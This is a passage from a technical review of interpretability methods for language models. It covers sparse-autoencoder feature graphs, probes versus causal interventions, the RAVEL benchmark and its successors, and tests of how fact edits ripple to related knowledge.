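If a "photosynthesis" feature is active in 40 sentences, a "chloroplast" feature is active in 30, and both are active in 20, then J is 20/(40 + 30 − 20), or 0.4. A second version has arrows from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's computation between the two layers using only a few active units at a time. An arrow means that the first feature tends to activate a transcoder unit, that this unit promotes the second feature, and that all three are active on the same word.

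The program then writes a short phrase for each link, using sentences where both features are active and sentences where only one is. The sentences with only one active feature help when a feature's name is misleading. For example, a feature labelled "yellow" had a strong link to one for national parks, and the sentences showed that the connection was Yellowstone, not the colour.

Winnicki and colleagues checked the graph against the book's chapters. Features from the same chapter lay close together, and sections on the respiratory system formed overlapping but distinct groups within one region. The first filter weakens this evidence because it favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. A graph of ordinary words might also recover the chapters, since "lung" and "breath" tend to appear in the same ones. Building that word graph would show how much the features add, and repeating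 the analysis on a second biology textbook would show whether the links depend on this one.

An investigator could check some of the links against existing knowledge graphs, looking up those the program labels "is a kind of" in WordNet and those it labels "is part of" or "is used for" in ConceptNet. People would have to judge any links missing from these graphs. This would test whether the phrases are true, but a true phrase can still misdescribe what the model does. For example, "Chloroplasts carry out photosynthesis" is true, but the two features may be active together only because the textbook discusses them together.

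The arrows need a different check, and Winnicki and colleagues don't claim that the arrows show the model's unique causal structure. An investigator could set the first feature in a linked pair to zero and see whether the second weakens, then repeat this with unlinked pairs for comparison. They could also test whether features for a category control the model's answers. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, tried this on Qwen3 8B with classes from sources including Wikidata and WordNet. Swapping SAE features between two things, such as Amsterdam and Australia, changed the model's answer about the first one's category 47% of the time and left other facts about it intact only 35% of the time.

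## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A good probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the part of the hidden state that carries a fact. The model's answer should then change as the graph predicts, while its answers about other facts should stay the same. The best supervised methods now pass this test most of the time for some kinds of fact. Swapping the directions that a probe found did no better than leaving the model unchanged.

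### Why readable information can be idle

Suppose a model stores two numbers for each city, (1, 1) for French cities and (−1, −1) for Japanese ones. It answers "France" when the second number is positive and doesn't use the first. A probe that reads only the first number is right about every city, because the two numbers are always equal. But if we change Paris from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the probe switches to "Japan" while the model still answers "France".

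More generally, if the model's preference for "France" over "Japan" is u · h, moving the hidden state h a distance δ along the probe's direction w changes that preference by

δ (u · w)

This is zero when the two directions are at right angles, as they are here. Testing on unchanged hidden states would not reveal that it is zero, and neither would recording only how the probe responds to an edit, as Diera and Scherp did.

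### Four tests for having a concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that concepts must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and combine into larger thoughts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned these criteria into four tests for image networks. They drew pictures in 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of smooth ovals.

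| Test | What it requires | Result for five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The label follows the features that define the class | About 98% correct |
| Type | A probe for "oval" also works on classes it wasn't trained on | About 75% after training on one class per concept, higher with more |
| Modular | After layout is removed, shape and edge are still readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | After layout is removed, the network can't tell layouts apart | All failed |

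In the causal test, the networks still distinguished classes that differ only in layout, even when a probe could no longer detect the layout. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "dax" as a single item alongside its parts and use only that item to pick a label.

The failure could also come from the removal method, which deleted only the most prominent direction for each concept. Deleting more directions damaged the other concepts too. The networks' labels came from a linear classifier that the researchers had trained on top, so the test measured what that classifier used. Still, these networks would have done well on three of the four tests, and only the intervention gave a reason for doubt.

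### RAVEL: change the country, keep the language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this kind for language models. It takes its entities from existing datasets rather than one knowledge graph, but its facts have the form of triples, such as (Paris, country, France). Each entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
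| City | 3,552 | Country, language, continent, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

To test whether a method has found where a model keeps a city's country, the researchers:

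1. run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the hidden state of "Tokyo"
2. run it on "Paris is in the country of" and replace only the "country" part of the hidden state of "Paris" with Tokyo's
3. check that the answer changes from "France" to "Japan"
4. make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" and check that the answer is still "French".

Cause is the share of replacements that change the target attribute to the new value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute alone, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is

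Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The test uses only facts that the model gets right, so a method that changes nothing scores about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso. Its combined score is about 50%, which any useful method has to beat.

The strongest method in the study builds on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a small set of directions from examples of the outcome it should produce. If the rows of a matrix R are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the replacement is

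h_new = h_Paris + Rᵀ (R h_Tokyo − R h_Paris)

Everything outside the chosen directions stays unchanged. Ordinary DAS trains R only to change the target attribute, while the multi-task version, MDAS, also trains it to preserve the other attributes. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
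| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The probe was trained to find every direction from which a linear classifier could read the attribute, yet swapping those directions scored about the same as making no swap. MDAS scored better while changing only about 4% of the dimensions.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any of the supervised methods. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude changed together, but language and continent could be separated. Separation improved with depth. For the country directions, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

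### Newer supervised methods and SAEs

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose which tokens and directions to change. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 84.7% over the five types, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. Scores varied widely between types. For physical objects, Cause was 92.7% and Iso was 97.2%. For occupations, Iso was 99.1% but Cause was only 50.4%, so about half of the replacements failed to change the answer.

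*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three attributes of cities. Besides DAS, it tested masks trained to select which individual neurons or which SAE features of the hidden state to swap. The table shows percent accuracy at the best layer. Half of the questions are about the changed attribute, so swapping nothing would again score about 50%.

| Model and attribute | DAS | Neurons | SAE features |
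|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 85 | 71 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 67 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, language | 70 | 58 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 83 | 80 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country | 64 | 59 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, language | 70 | 64 | 57 |

SAE features were no better than neurons overall, even though SAEs are meant to separate concepts. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the right outcomes, while an SAE's directions are fixed before the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, methods that allow curved rather than straight-line features improved substantially.

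SAEs look better in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests that includes a version of RAVEL with cities and Nobel laureates. Huang and colleagues picked SAE features with a classifier, whereas this version picks them by training a mask on 7,000 examples to maximise Cause and Iso together. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best among SAEs of the usual sparsity.

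Results from 2026 suggest RAVEL scores have levelled off. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 0.706 for a widely used SAE. An SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduces feature absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raised a more serious problem. They trained some SAEs with feature directions kept close to their random starting points, and others with directions left completely random. All the SAEs in this table take activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B as input.

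| What the test swaps | Score |
|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0.87 |
| SAE held near random directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.73 |
| Fully trained SAE (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.72 |
| Widely used SAE (Chanin) | 0.706 |
| SAE with fixed random directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.57–0.62 |
| Nothing | About 0.50 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that editing scores alone can't be used to distinguish learned features from random ones. Their "near random" features had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which still lets a feature gain a new component 0.6 times its length. The SAEs with truly random directions scored clearly lower, though they still beat doing nothing, probably because a trained mask can find a useful combination among more than 70,000 features. A score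 of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that an SAE has a feature for "country", and a score of 0.72 is only moderate evidence.

### Changing a fact and following its consequences

RAVEL counts it as a mistake if changing Paris's country to Japan in a model also changes its continent to Asia. This is odd if you think in terms of a knowledge graph, where a city in Japan should also be in Asia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a city's country entails its continent, but they are testing whether a model stores the two separately. Tests of ripple effects instead measure whether the consequences of a changed fact change with it.

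Suppose someone edits a model so that Lyon is in Japan. The tester replaces (Lyon, country, France) with (Lyon, country, Japan), applies rules like those in the section on logic, and sorts nearby facts into three groups:

| Fact | Before | After | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Lyon's country | Paris | Tokyo | Follows from (Japan, capital, Tokyo) |
| Currency of Lyon's country | Euro | Yen | Follows from (Japan, currency, yen) |
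| Is Lyon one of Japan's cities? | No | Yes | The same fact in reverse |
| Capital of France | Paris | Paris | Doesn't depend on Lyon |
| Country of Osaka | Japan | Japan | Doesn't depend on Lyon |
| Lyon's continent | Europe | Unclear | Did the city move, or only the border? |
| Language people speak in Lyon | French | Unclear | The same question |

The last two rows are a problem even for simple geography. Cayenne is in France and in South America, so the rule that a city is on its country's main continent has exceptions. The graph may also store (Lyon, continent, Europe) as a separate triple, and replacing Lyon's country won't remove it. The tester has to decide which stored facts depend on the edited one, and should leave the unclear ones out of the score.

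The score should cover the consequences and the unrelated facts as well as the edited fact. Suppose an edited model says that Lyon is in Japan, but changes only one of the three consequences and keeps both unrelated facts. It scores 100% on the edited fact, 33% on the consequences and 100% on the unrelated facts. A test of the edited fact alone would miss the two consequences that didn't change.

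The arithmetic of a common editing method suggests why consequences get lost. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the weight matrix W of one layer. If k is the layer's input for "Lyon" and v is the output that makes the model answer "Japan", the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − W k) uᵀ, with u · k = 1

so that W′k = v. For any other input k′, the output changes by (u · k′)(v − W k). If a question mentions only Japan, u · k′ may be close to zero, and the model will list Japan's cities as before. A question about Lyon's population, on the other hand, does pass through the edited output, so the edit can damage a fact that should have stayed fixed.

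Huang and colleagues point to two tests built on such entailments. For RippleEdits, published in 2024, Cohen and colleagues used Wikidata to derive the consequences of about 5,000 edits. The editing methods they tried often failed to change the related facts, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. MQuAKE, published in 2023, contains questions that take several steps to answer, such as who is married to the head of government after an edit changes who holds the office. Edited models usually recalled the new fact but often answered these questions incorrectly.

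Editing activations rather than weights can also mislead a tester. In the 2026 experiments on hierarchies, the edits changed the continent more often than the country, so a ripple test that checked only continents would have counted many failed edits as successes. The tester should therefore count a consequence only when the edited fact has also changed.

### Can an intervention create the effect it measures?

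An intervention can push a model into a state that no real input produces. If the model then behaves differently, the change may be weak evidence of how it normally works. This objection applies especially to setting activations to zero or adding a large vector.

The usual reply is to use only values from real runs. Huang and colleagues take the new "country" value from a sentence about Tokyo, and Mueller and colleagues defend this kind of patching because the model does reach such values by itself. This is a good reply to the complaint about zeros and large vectors, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the combination of values can still be new. In the example at the start of this section, −1 is a normal first number and 1 is a normal second number, but no city has (−1, 1).

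Supervised methods can even exploit this. Add a third number to the example that is 0 for every city, and let the model's preference for France be the second number plus twice the third. Paris is now (1, 1, 0) and Tokyo (−1, −1, 0). Suppose the method picks the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which mixes the idle first number with the unused third one. Replacing Paris's value along that direction with Tokyo's gives

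(1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1)

The preference is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model answers "Japan". The test finds a cause, even though the first number still has no effect and the third never varies in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023. A researcher can check for it by comparing each part of the patched state with the range it takes on real inputs.

Sun and colleagues worried that their method might add information to the model instead of finding what was already there. If their second network could see which attribute the question asks about, it could learn to make a replacement only when that attribute was the target, so they hid that part of the question from it. They also limited each change to 128 of 4,096 dimensions and matched tokens one to one.

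One result is still a reason for caution. If the model keeps a city's country in one place, a method should read and write it there. The best version usually read from the last token of a name but, in three-token names, wrote to the token before it. A version designed to treat the two sentences alike averaged 76.9%, barely above MDAS's 76.0%. The freedom to treat them differently may have let the best version find a real path through the model, or only a more effective way to steer it.

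However, supervised methods can't make every hypothesis look true. Mueller and colleagues also looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, but on Gemma 2 2B, DAS and the other methods performed at chance.

### Would this work for ConceptNet?

No published test of this kind appears to take its expected consequences from ConceptNet. RAVEL's physical objects and occupations come closest. An object's colour or texture resembles ConceptNet's HasProperty relation, its biological category resembles IsA, and an occupation's workplace resembles AtLocation. The high scores for objects suggest that researchers can change one everyday property without disturbing the others. The feature swaps by Zhang and colleagues in the last section, which used categories from WordNet and Wikidata, did much worse at leaving other facts intact.

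ConceptNet's relations would make both halves of RAVEL's score harder to calculate. RAVEL expects a single new value, but everyday relations seldom have just one. It is also unclear which other properties should change as a result. Suppose an intervention takes the value of "made of" from a sentence about bottles and makes a model treat a hammer as made of glass. The hammer should now be breakable and still have a handle. People could disagree about whether it would still be used for driving nails, and ConceptNet has no rule that settles the question.

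A tester could instead show people the changed fact, ask which other facts would change, and keep only the answers on which nearly everyone agrees. For the glass hammer, people might agree that "it can shatter" is a consequence and that "it has a handle" should stay fixed. The test would cover fewer relations than RAVEL does, but the tester could more easily attribute a wrong answer to the model or the intervention rather than to the answer key.
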